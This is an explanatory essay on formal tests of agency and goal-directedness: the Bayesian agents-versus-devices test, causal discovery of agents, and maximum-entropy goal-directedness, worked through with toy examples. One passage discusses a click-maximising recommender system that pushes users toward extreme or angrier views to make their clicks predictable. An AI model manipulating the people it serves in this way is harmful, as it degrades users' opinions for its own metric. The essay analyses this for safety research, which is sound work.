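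It is also useful to compare these results with pure guessing, though the paper doesn't do so. With four actions, guessing gives a loss of 1.39 nats per step. Its loss for the circling path would be 34.7 nats, so assuming a goal predicts that path worse than guessing does. For the slow trip to the blue balloon, the loss from guessing would be 91.5 nats. Both descriptions predict the trip better than that, and the description that assumes a goal predicts it better than the other, although the trip took nearly twice as long as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy journey there is unlikely without the goal.

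The wall-follower is harder to judge by intuition, since it might seem to be trying to avoid walls. The experiment didn't test that goal, which was not among the four candidates. Including it would probably not have changed the result, because a wall-avoider could move in almost any direction in open space, so the goal would predict little, whereas a rule to keep going and turn at walls predicts nearly every move.

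The random path shows the problem with having no "neither" option. Guessing would take 138.6 nats, fewer than either description, but the test still gives "device" a probability of 92%. Applying the device formula to the action counts printed in the paper for this run does give 141.64 nats. So a verdict of "device" can mean that the system follows a simple rule, or only that the goals predicted its actions slightly worse than a set of rules that also predicted them poorly. Reading the nat totals along with the probability shows which is the case.

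### Agents that change their minds

People often change goals partway through a journey, and a model that assumes a single fixed goal would treat the steps before the change as errors. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a mixture over sequences of goals for the path with a change of target. In this mixture, the agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The closed form for the error rate ε didn't combine well with switching, so they averaged over 50 fixed values of ε instead.

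Each switch at step t adds roughly the logarithm of t + 1, plus the logarithm of the number of goals, to the description length of the path. With four goals, a switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats. Allowing switches reduced the path's description length from 92.14 to 30.30 nats. A system that changed its target every few steps would add so many of these terms that it would soon be easier to describe as a device.

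The model also gives a running estimate of the current goal. Between steps 3 and 19 of this path, the magenta balloon looked unlikely, but the other three remained hard to tell apart. The model assigned a high probability to the green balloon only after the triangle passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

### Relative to an observer

Without the switching model, the device description of the same path would have been favored by 27.7 nats. Two observers could therefore watch the same movements, apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions with near certainty, because only one allowed for changes of mind. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also call their definition of agency relative in the paper's subtitle.

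The even starting odds matter less than the choice of goals and devices. An observer who started with only a 1% probability for "agent" would still reach about 90% after seeing the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon. But in the experiment, the agent model uses a full map of the grid, while the devices react only to the next cell. If the devices had had a sensor that pointed to the magenta balloon, "follow the sensor" would have been a simple reactive rule for the same path, and the triangle would have been as borderline as the thermostat.

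Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on the observer's abilities. As jbkjr explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Dennett thought that how well the intentional stance predicts a system is objective, but only for a given observer. In a comment there, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of Martians who could predict our every move from physics, and to whom humans might not look like agents.

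In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point beyond goals. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, the observer could draw a thermostat's boundary around the sensor and switch, or include the heater. The observer must also decide whether the thermostat counts as adapting, since its output changes with the temperature but the rule connecting them stays fixed. Finally, the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C.

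Orseau and colleagues' test settles only part of this list. It assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so the boundary and the source of action are fixed before the calculation begins.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames and a proof for later work. They show convincingly that the choices have to be made, but calling them arbitrary goes too far. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select a frame, and if it can, some frames are better than others. In the path with a change of target, the observer who allowed for switching predicted the moves far better than the one who didn't, which is a good reason to prefer that observer's model. The same comparison doesn't work between boundaries, because an observer who includes the heater and one who leaves it out are predicting different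 outputs.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Orseau and colleagues claimed no more than that for their probability. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. A newer formal account, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), defines agents only relative to a choice of what to observe, how far ahead to look and which policy maintains the system.

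### When there is little to compress

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a more technical objection. It interprets the test as checking whether a goal allows a shorter description of a system's behaviour. If a system makes a single choice between two options, a full description of its policy is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

The neighbour with the umbrella shows that the test can favour a goal even when the behaviour is very simple. Suppose she takes or leaves her umbrella correctly on ten mornings, five with a forecast of rain and five without. With two actions and one context for each forecast, the device likelihood is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The agent likelihood, for the single goal of staying dry without carrying things needlessly, is 1/11. The probability of "agent" is then 77%, and it would be 96% after 100 such mornings.

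But that rise occurs because the device formula has a separate fitted error rate for each forecast, while the agent formula has only one. If the devices were instead four fixed rules (always take the umbrella, never take it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite) with equal weights and one shared error rate, the goal could never be more than twice as probable as the devices. The probability would then level off at 67%, however many mornings the observer watched.

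In the town where it never rains, there is only one context and the neighbour never takes her umbrella, so both likelihoods are 1/(N + 1) and the probability stays at exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues have this case in mind, and their objection fully holds here. It is less damaging than it sounds, though, because 50% is a reasonable answer for someone who has seen only dry mornings, and the test doesn't wrongly classify the neighbour as a device.

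Their more serious complaint is that the test uses only a system's actual behavior. It can therefore mistake a system that behaves optimally by accident for an agent, and more observations of the same kind would not correct the error.

### Other baselines and other evidence

A direct successor, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), simplifies the comparison so that it can work on larger systems. Its score for a policy is the probability of getting that policy by choosing a reward function at random and solving for its best policy, divided by the probability of getting it by picking actions at random. In practice, Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the score is p/(1 − p). In random environments with ten states, the most informative feature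 was whether a policy stayed where it was, which the more goal-directed policies tended not to do.

The simplification replaces the mixture of devices with random choice of actions. This is an important loss, because a reactive rule such as wall-following no longer gets credit for being simple. Xu and Rivera call the original definition more elegant. They also tested a related idea by fine-tuning copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token and others from only one random token per sequence. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity could still do so on a different set of maths problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, but the link between sparse training and having a goal is an assumption, which Rajcic and Søgaard single out for criticism.

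Other researchers have changed the question rather than the baseline. *Agents and Devices* asks whether a system's behaviour is better predicted by describing it as an agent or as a device. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead asks whether the system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs and acting on them optimally. This requires a model of the system's internal states, which the agent-device test does not need. Consistency can also be too easy to achieve. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment. They see this as a challenge for the Bayesian test, which McGregor helped devise.

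Whatever the baseline, a model that fits past behaviour well may not predict behaviour in new conditions. In his comments on jbkjr's post, Shah says that arguments about the danger of AI concern situations unlike any that people have observed, and he sees no reason why a goal that has predicted a system's behaviour so far must keep predicting it there. jbkjr replies that an observer can demand a model that works in new situations, but agrees that this requires further assumptions about what produces the behaviour. Recent proposals seek evidence about what produces it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that observers need to know what a system could do under different conditions, since circumstances may prevent it from acting as it otherwise would. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*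 proposes experiments that intervene on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

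## How does causal discovery find an agent in a graph?

Kenton and colleagues made this kind of experiment part of their definition of an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm sets its price because it expects that price to bring the most profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different amount.

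Kenton and colleagues want the experimenter to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether the system starts to behave differently. Cutting holes in the neighbour's umbrella and letting her find out is an experiment of this type. Most tests of persistence instead push a system off course but leave the effects of its actions unchanged. For example, a bacterium that a current has carried sideways still moves forward when it swims.

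Causal discovery produces a diagram, whereas the Bayesian test gives a probability. The diagram shows which variables are decisions, which outcomes those decisions serve, and how many agents there are.

### Variables and the rules behind them

An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event or quantity, such as whether the neighbour takes her umbrella this morning and whether she gets wet. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. They pair each one with a mechanism variable, which sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind taking the umbrella is the neighbour's policy, and the mechanism behind getting wet includes how waterproof the umbrella is.

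Researchers who use causal models in machine learning commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. For example, polishing a floor makes people slip more often, but it doesn't change how gravity works. Agents violate this assumption because their policies depend on how the rest of the world works. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanism variables, and they find agents by looking for arrows that point into a policy.

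Whether an agent can adapt its policy to a change depends on when the change happens. If someone cuts holes in the umbrella overnight, the neighbour will still take it on the next wet morning, because she settled on her policy before the damage. After a few soakings, she'll probably change her policy and leave it at home. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls an intervention post-policy if it comes after the agent has chosen a policy, and pre-policy if it comes early enough for the agent to take it into account. Post-policy interventions act on object-level variables, and pre-policy interventions act on mechanisms.

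The distinction is easiest to apply to a system that faces the same situation many times and learns only from earlier rounds. Changing a single round after learning has settled is an object-level intervention, while a change that lasts through all the rounds is a mechanism intervention. Observing the policy takes many rounds because one choice isn't enough to estimate the probabilities behind it.

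### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets no clue about where the cheese is on any given run, so it has to rely on what it learned from earlier runs.

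Choosing right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.3. The next table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the placing of the cheese.

| Keeps its footing (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
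|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Reversing either probability reverses the best choice, and reversing both restores it. Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice changes only when p or q crosses one half. At p = 0.6 the ice is more slippery than before, but a perfectly rational mouse still goes right every time. An experimenter who tried only changes this small would see no response and might conclude that the mouse doesn't care about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore aren't quite right when they say, in their online summary of the paper, that the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery.

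### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by a leave-one-out procedure. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, changes the possible cause and checks whether the possible effect responds. The first algorithm applies this test to every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. For the mouse, it finds the object-level arrows from direction to position and from position to cheese. It also finds arrows into the mouse's policy from the mechanisms for position (the ice) and for getting cheese (where the cheese tends to be).

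The arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy, even though the mouse chooses before it eats. The cause still comes before its effect, because the mouse formed its policy during earlier runs.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, though it presumably cares only about the cheese. To separate what an agent values in itself from what it values as a means, the algorithm marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

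- V's mechanism still responds to W's under at least one way of cutting W off from its effects.
- V's mechanism does not respond to W's under any way of cutting V off from its effects.

The experimenter cuts a variable off by changing the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects, so that those variables no longer depend on their causes. The agent must know about the cut for its policy to respond.

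If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on 90% of runs wherever it ends up, its position no longer affects whether it eats, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The arrow from the ice to the policy therefore fails the first condition and isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets the first condition. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. The arrow also meets the second condition. If the experimenter always puts the mouse in the right-hand square, whichever way it tries to go, moving the cheese changes how often the mouse eats but gives it no reason to prefer one direction.

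The paper's informal explanation of the second condition contradicts the formal definition. The explanation describes checking whether the mechanism still responds after the cut, but the definition requires it to stop responding. Roman Leventov pointed this out in a comment on the LessWrong version of Kenton and colleagues' summary.

The second algorithm uses the marked arrows to label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, W is a utility and V is a decision. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the example, the direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility, the position is a chance variable, and there is one agent. For a simple chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no arrows between mechanisms, the algorithm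 finds no agents.

### What the proofs assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no other agent shares any of them.
- Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the policy that maximises its expected utility.
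- An agent that has several equally good policies chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The rule about ties matters when the experimenter puts the mouse in the right-hand square regardless of its choice, because both directions are then equally good. Without the rule, the mouse could switch direction at random whenever the cheese moved. It would then seem to respond to the cheese, and the arrow would lose its terminal label.

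The theorem's guarantee that the method never mistakes anything else for a decision depends on the fourth assumption, that nothing else responds the way a decision does. Kenton and colleagues claim that even without the full list of assumptions, the second algorithm will identify any decision whose outcome matters enough to the agent, provided that the graph includes the right variables and the experimenter can change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. However, it may then also label other things as decisions.

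The paper gives two examples in which the first assumption fails. In one, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, so both have the same utility, and the algorithm treats all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. In the other, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's utility but not the first agent's, which depends on the second agent's choice. The algorithm classifies the first agent's decision as part of the background, even though the second agent responds to the first agent's policy and the first could gain by anticipating that response.

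A third algorithm does the reverse, converting a labelled diagram into a graph of mechanisms. Converting a diagram into a graph of mechanisms and back returns the original diagram under the same five assumptions. Starting from a graph of mechanisms instead loses any arrow into the mechanism of something that isn't a decision, because a diagram of decisions and utilities can't represent such an arrow.

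### A recommender that adapts to its users

An arrow of that type matters for the safety of recommender systems. A system that gets utility from clicks may get more of it by nudging people toward extreme views, since extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt (later one of Kenton's co-authors) and others proposed basing the system's utility on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, instead of on actual clicks. In their diagram, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. They concluded that the system had no incentive to influence opinions.

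Kenton and colleagues note that engineers who follow common practice fit the click predictor to records of past users. Suppose angry videos make people angrier and angry people click more. The records would then contain many clicks after angry videos, the predictor would learn this pattern, and the recommender would choose angry videos. If people's opinions didn't change so easily, the predictor would learn a different pattern and the recommender would choose differently. So the graph has an arrow from how recommendations change opinions to how the system predicts clicks, and another from there to the recommender's policy.

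Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can be seen as influencing users in a goal-directed way. The worry is reasonable, and the arrows show that the policy depends on how easily people change their minds, which is enough to undermine the earlier argument for safety. But the arrows don't make changing opinions a goal of the system, since the paper still labels predicted clicks as the only utility. The conclusion also depends on how engineers built the predictor. The 2021 proposal was probably meant for a predictor built another way, which wouldn't create the arrow, but its diagram doesn't distinguish between the two.

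### What makes something a mechanism?

The analyst has to sort variables into object-level variables and mechanisms before running the method, and the paper gives no general rule for doing so. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result can depend on this choice. In its example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and walks toward it. The analyst could treat the position of the cheese as an object-level variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism, since it sets which direction leads to cheese. The causal structure is the same either way, but MacDermott and colleagues say that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms.

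Kenton and colleagues require every object-level variable to have a mechanism. Given a graph without mechanisms, their first algorithm as written returns an error rather than the result "no agent". The analyst would have to add the missing mechanisms, including one for how the mouse's movements affect its chance of eating, and then change that mechanism. If the experimenter rewarded the mouse for walking away from the cheese, a mouse that could learn would change its policy, and the algorithm would find an agent.

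The objection still applies to a mouse born with a fixed rule of walking toward any cheese it sees. If the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable, the mouse follows the same rule wherever the cheese is, so it isn't an agent. If the position is a mechanism, turning left or right to follow the cheese counts as a change of policy, so the mouse is an agent. Abel and colleagues find the same ambiguity in reinforcement-learning policies.

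Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, wrote in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary that someone first has to decide what counts as a policy in a physical system. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and he thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

Everitt replied that repetition gives a natural way to sort the variables. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. Its way of choosing in the second round depends on its choice and payout in the first, which depended on the machines' odds. If the analyst leaves out the first round's choice and payout, an arrow remains from the odds to the program's way of choosing. Choices and payouts occur anew each round, so they are object-level variables,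 while the odds and the program's way of choosing carry over between rounds and are therefore mechanisms.

Everitt's reply is a good one for systems that learn over many similar trials, but it doesn't help with a system that acts only once. It also settles the case of the mouse with the fixed rule if the cheese can move on every run, because the cheese's position is then an object-level variable. But the analyst still has to decide what a round is. If the cheese stayed on one side for a whole day of runs, its position would look like a mechanism again. Leventov adds that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others who know this will plan for it. For people, there may therefore be no clear separation between what happens within a round and what carries over.

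The result also depends on which variables the graph includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples has a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if only the blueprint is left out, and the utility if only the readings are. Each label is reasonable relative to the chosen variables, since a designer chooses a blueprint to get a good thermometer and wants the thermometer for its readings. The abstract for the journal version, reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly claims to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

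The number of agents the algorithm finds can also depend on which variables the graph includes. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. With all the variables included, the algorithm finds two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to take the actions the critic rates highly. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton said in a comment that he expected the algorithm to still find at least one agent after such simplifications, but had no results to show it.

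### A yes-or-no answer

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method divides systems into agents and non-agents, although Dennett's view, which inspired it, allows for degrees. Suppose that when the cheese moves, one mouse changes its policy completely and another becomes only slightly more likely to go left. The method would count both as agents if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the smaller change.

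The criticism is fair, but besides a yes or no, the diagram separates ends from means and one agent's decisions from another's. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a graded score, but the analyst must first propose which variables are decisions and which utility function or target variables those decisions might serve. They also acknowledge that causal discovery may have an advantage, because seeing how behaviour changes under intervention could distinguish a true goal from one that only happens to fit the behaviour seen so far.

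*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes adaptation in a graded account of agency. It proposes that a system's degree of "functional agency" depends on how the system generates its actions, how well it models their outcomes, and whether it can change its behaviour when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. Models of outcomes range from correlations, to the effects of taking an action, to what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

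### How practical is the method?

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithms are theoretical and not readily usable. Kenton estimated in a comment that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this seems to count only the pairs of variables. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the procedure in the paper checks every combination of values for all the others. With 20 variables that can each take two values, there are 380 ordered pairs, and each could require checking up to 262,144 combinations. The paper notes that faster algorithms exist if analysts are willing to make further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables, though this can change which ones count as decisions.

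Multiple agents create another difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that choose at the same moment, where each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy. They argue that working out rational behaviour quickly becomes infeasible because the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Causal discovery avoids some of this work because the experimenter observes how the mice respond instead of calculating how they should. But Kenton and colleagues assume that each set of mechanisms leads to only one pattern of behaviour, and competing mice might settle into any of several.

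Everitt argues that the experiment need only be possible in principle. He thinks its main value is in making informal arguments about agents precise, and he doesn't expect anyone to automate the discovery of causal graphs soon. When Leventov objected that the paper repeatedly mentions empirical data and real systems, Everitt admitted that he had at first put the point too strongly. The recommender example supports him, because it exposed a gap in a safety argument without an experiment. His defence is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular trained system is an agent.

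No published study appears to have run the discovery algorithms on a real system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the observer can design environments and test the agent in them. The paper expresses doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models.

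*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the underlying theory by allowing each agent to know about some interventions and not others, as when a shop tells its staff about a price change but not its customers. It also allows a game to have more than one outcome, and evaluates each question across all the outcomes that rational players might reach. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses randomised interventions to measure how a system and its surroundings affect each other, but the observer still has to specify the boundary between them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a language model performs a task with how well it could perform if it made full use of its abilities, on a scale where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. This approach is more practical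 but does not address the discovery of agents.

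## How does maximum-entropy goal-directedness put a number on a policy?

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores the existing policy, whereas causal discovery tests whether a policy would change. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better they can predict the policy's actions by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming every available action is equally likely.

### The most random way to do equally well

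Like Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues have to allow for agents that make mistakes. They replace the error rate with a family of model policies for each utility function, covering every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could attain, the family includes the most random (highest-entropy) policy that attains it. Choosing this policy adds the fewest assumptions, because an observer who knows only how successful an agent is has no grounds for assuming anything else about its habits.

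MEG is the predictive gain of the best model in this family:

MEG = max over models m of the average of Σ [ln m(action taken | situation) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The sum covers every decision in a run, and the average is over runs of the real policy. The logarithm is zero for an action to which the model gave probability 1 and strongly negative for one to which it gave a low probability.

In the settings for which the paper gives algorithms, the best model is always the one that earns the same average utility as the real policy. It follows, though this isn't stated in the paper, that MEG equals the entropy of completely random action minus the entropy of the most random policy that earns that same average utility. For a given utility function and environment, the score therefore depends only on the average utility the policy earns.

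### A mouse with one choice

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each with probability one half, and moves toward it or away from it. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so that its expected utility is 0.6. The most random policy with that expected utility also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. The average log probability of the mouse's actions under this model is

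0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, the matching model predicts every move with certainty, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

For a single decision, each model gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of that action), where β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action. The table gives the values for several mice.

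| Moves toward the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 50% to 80% correct adds 0.19 nats, and going from 80% to 100% adds another 0.50. A mouse that is usually right can have a low score because occasional mistakes make its behaviour much harder to predict.

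MEG counts only the predictability that the goal explains. Suppose a mouse always goes to cheese on its left but reaches cheese on its right only 60% of the time. It succeeds on 80% of runs overall, so its MEG is again 0.19. An observer who knew about the bias toward the left could predict its moves better, gaining 0.36 nats over guessing, but wanting cheese doesn't explain the bias. A mouse that goes left every time, wherever the cheese is, has a MEG of zero for cheese because it eats no more often than a mouse moving at random, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

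### Mistakes and their cost

Orseau and colleagues' error rate treats all wrong actions alike, whereas in MEG's models, worse mistakes are rarer. If three tunnels lead to 10 crumbs, 9 crumbs and none, a model with β at 0.5 takes the first 62% of the time, the second 37.6% and the empty one 0.4%. A model with a flat error rate of 38% would enter the empty tunnel on 19% of runs.

The assumption is reasonable for an animal that can tell a small loss from a large one, but less so for a robot with a faulty motor, since a motor that fails at random is as likely to fail near a cliff as anywhere else.

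### Policies with many decisions

A Markov decision process is a series of decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and the action. The usual example is an agent moving around a grid. In such a process, a model policy has to account for later decisions, some of which it will also get wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues compute the models with soft value iteration, a method from earlier work by Brian Ziebart. It starts at the last decision, where the value of an action is just its expected utility, and works backward. At each earlier step,

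Q(action) = expected value of [utility now + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(next action))]

where the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The resulting *soft-optimal* policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q).

The logarithm gives extra value to situations with several good options. If two next actions are each worth 5, an ordinary planner values the situation at 5. The soft value is 5.69 when β is 1 and 5.07 when β is 10. The bonus arises because the model must be as random as possible at a given level of utility, and randomizing between two equally good actions doesn't lower utility. The paper proves that in a Markov decision process each attainable level of utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, and that this policy always has the soft-optimal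 form.

### Finding the best model

When the utility function is known, only β has to be found. The algorithm starts with some value of β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the real policy. It raises β if the real policy's expected utility is higher, lowers β if it is lower, and stops when the two match.

For the mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the target is an expected utility of 0.6. Each step adds to β the gap between this target and the model's expected utility. β starts at zero, where the model's expected utility is also zero, so the first step raises β to 0.6 and the model's expected utility to 0.537. The next two steps raise β to 0.663 and 0.683, and it settles at 0.693. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong answer. For a perfect policy, β would have to be infinite,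 so the algorithm approaches the correct score without reaching it.

Often the analyst doesn't know the utility function. For example, they may suspect that a recommender system influences its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class gives. The analyst can also name a set of target variables and allow every utility function of those variables. This adds little for the mouse and the cheese, because rescaling doesn't matter, which leaves only three cases: liking cheese, disliking it and being indifferent.

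In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a second algorithm adjusts the network and β together. The algorithm raises the utility of states that the real policy visits more often than the model does, and lowers the utility of states that the real policy visits less often. (The printed update rule for the network starts from β instead of the network's own parameters, evidently a misprint.) There can be several local maxima, so the algorithm may stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, which makes its result a lower bound on the true score.

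Neither algorithm requires a causal graph, but both require the ability to run other policies in the environment. Recorded runs can replace the real policy in the calculation but not the environment, because the models' expected utilities depend on what would have happened after actions the system never took.

### Scale, limits and influence

A utility function has no natural unit, and a measure of goal-directedness shouldn't change when someone doubles every utility or adds 5 to each. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same in both cases. If the utilities double, the best β halves, and the model policy doesn't change.

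Fixing β at 1, as researchers often do in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour), would make the score depend on the scale of the utility function. The paper reports that doubling the mouse's utility function would then improve the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, figures that fit the mouse that always moves toward the cheese. For the 80% mouse, doubling would worsen it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the −0.69 of random guessing. An arbitrary choice of unit could therefore make one mouse look more goal-directed and the other less.

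MEG can't be negative, because the random policy is always one of the models. Its upper limit is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. A policy reaches the limit if it is the only one that earns the highest possible utility. Ten two-way choices allow up to 6.93 nats, ten times the limit for one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over random action, and a longer task can provide more evidence. A score of 5 nats is therefore closer to the limit in a short task than in a long one with the same number of actions per decision. Dividing by the upper limit would put the 80% mouse at 28%, but the paper leaves the scores in nats.

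MEG is also zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. The neighbour tends to take her umbrella when it rains, but taking it doesn't change the weather. The expected amount of rain is the same under every policy she could follow, and the most random policy is to toss a coin each morning. Her MEG with respect to the weather is therefore zero, however closely her umbrella use matches the forecast.

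The target variables can include things the system doesn't control, as long as they also include something it does. Suppose someone picks red or blue with equal probability and tells a robot to fetch a ball of that colour, and the robot always obeys. If the target is only the colour of the ball, MEG is zero, since the robot brings back each colour half the time. If the target also includes the instruction, MEG is 0.69.

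### Goals that are only means

MEG can't always distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an observer who knows intermediate result S can learn nothing more about outcome T from the decision, then MEG is at least as high for S as for T. They call S a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because behaviour aimed at it looks the same as behaviour aimed at something valued in itself.

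Suppose a student studies to get into university, and studying affects admission only through the exam mark. A high mark gives a 90% chance of admission and a low mark 20%. An observer who assigns a utility of 1 to admission and 0 to rejection can instead assign 0.9 to a high mark and 0.2 to a low one. Every way of studying has the same expected utility under both functions, so both give the same models and the same score. Other utility functions of the mark might predict the student's behaviour better, which is why the theorem is worded "at least as high".

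The condition matters because an agent may want a means only in some circumstances. If rain is forecast on half of all mornings, the neighbour has an umbrella with her half the time, as she would if she tossed a coin. Her MEG with respect to having an umbrella is therefore zero, although it is positive with respect to staying dry without carrying things needlessly. The theorem doesn't apply to her because her decision is related to whether she gets wet through the forecast and the rain, as well as through the umbrella.

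MacDermott and colleagues conclude that observers don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of goals, since an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This holds only if the variables measured tomorrow include everything through which today's decisions affect next week. The result is useful for testing AI systems, whose long-term effects may be impossible to observe. Its drawback is that MEG gives the means at least as high a score as the end when decisions affect the end only through those means, whereas Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows were meant to separate the two.

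### Why failure scores as highly as success

In the last two rows of the mouse table, avoiding cheese gets the same score as seeking it. The invariance proof covers multiplying the utility function by any number except zero. Multiplying by −1 turns a liking for cheese into a dislike, so the family of models is the same for both.

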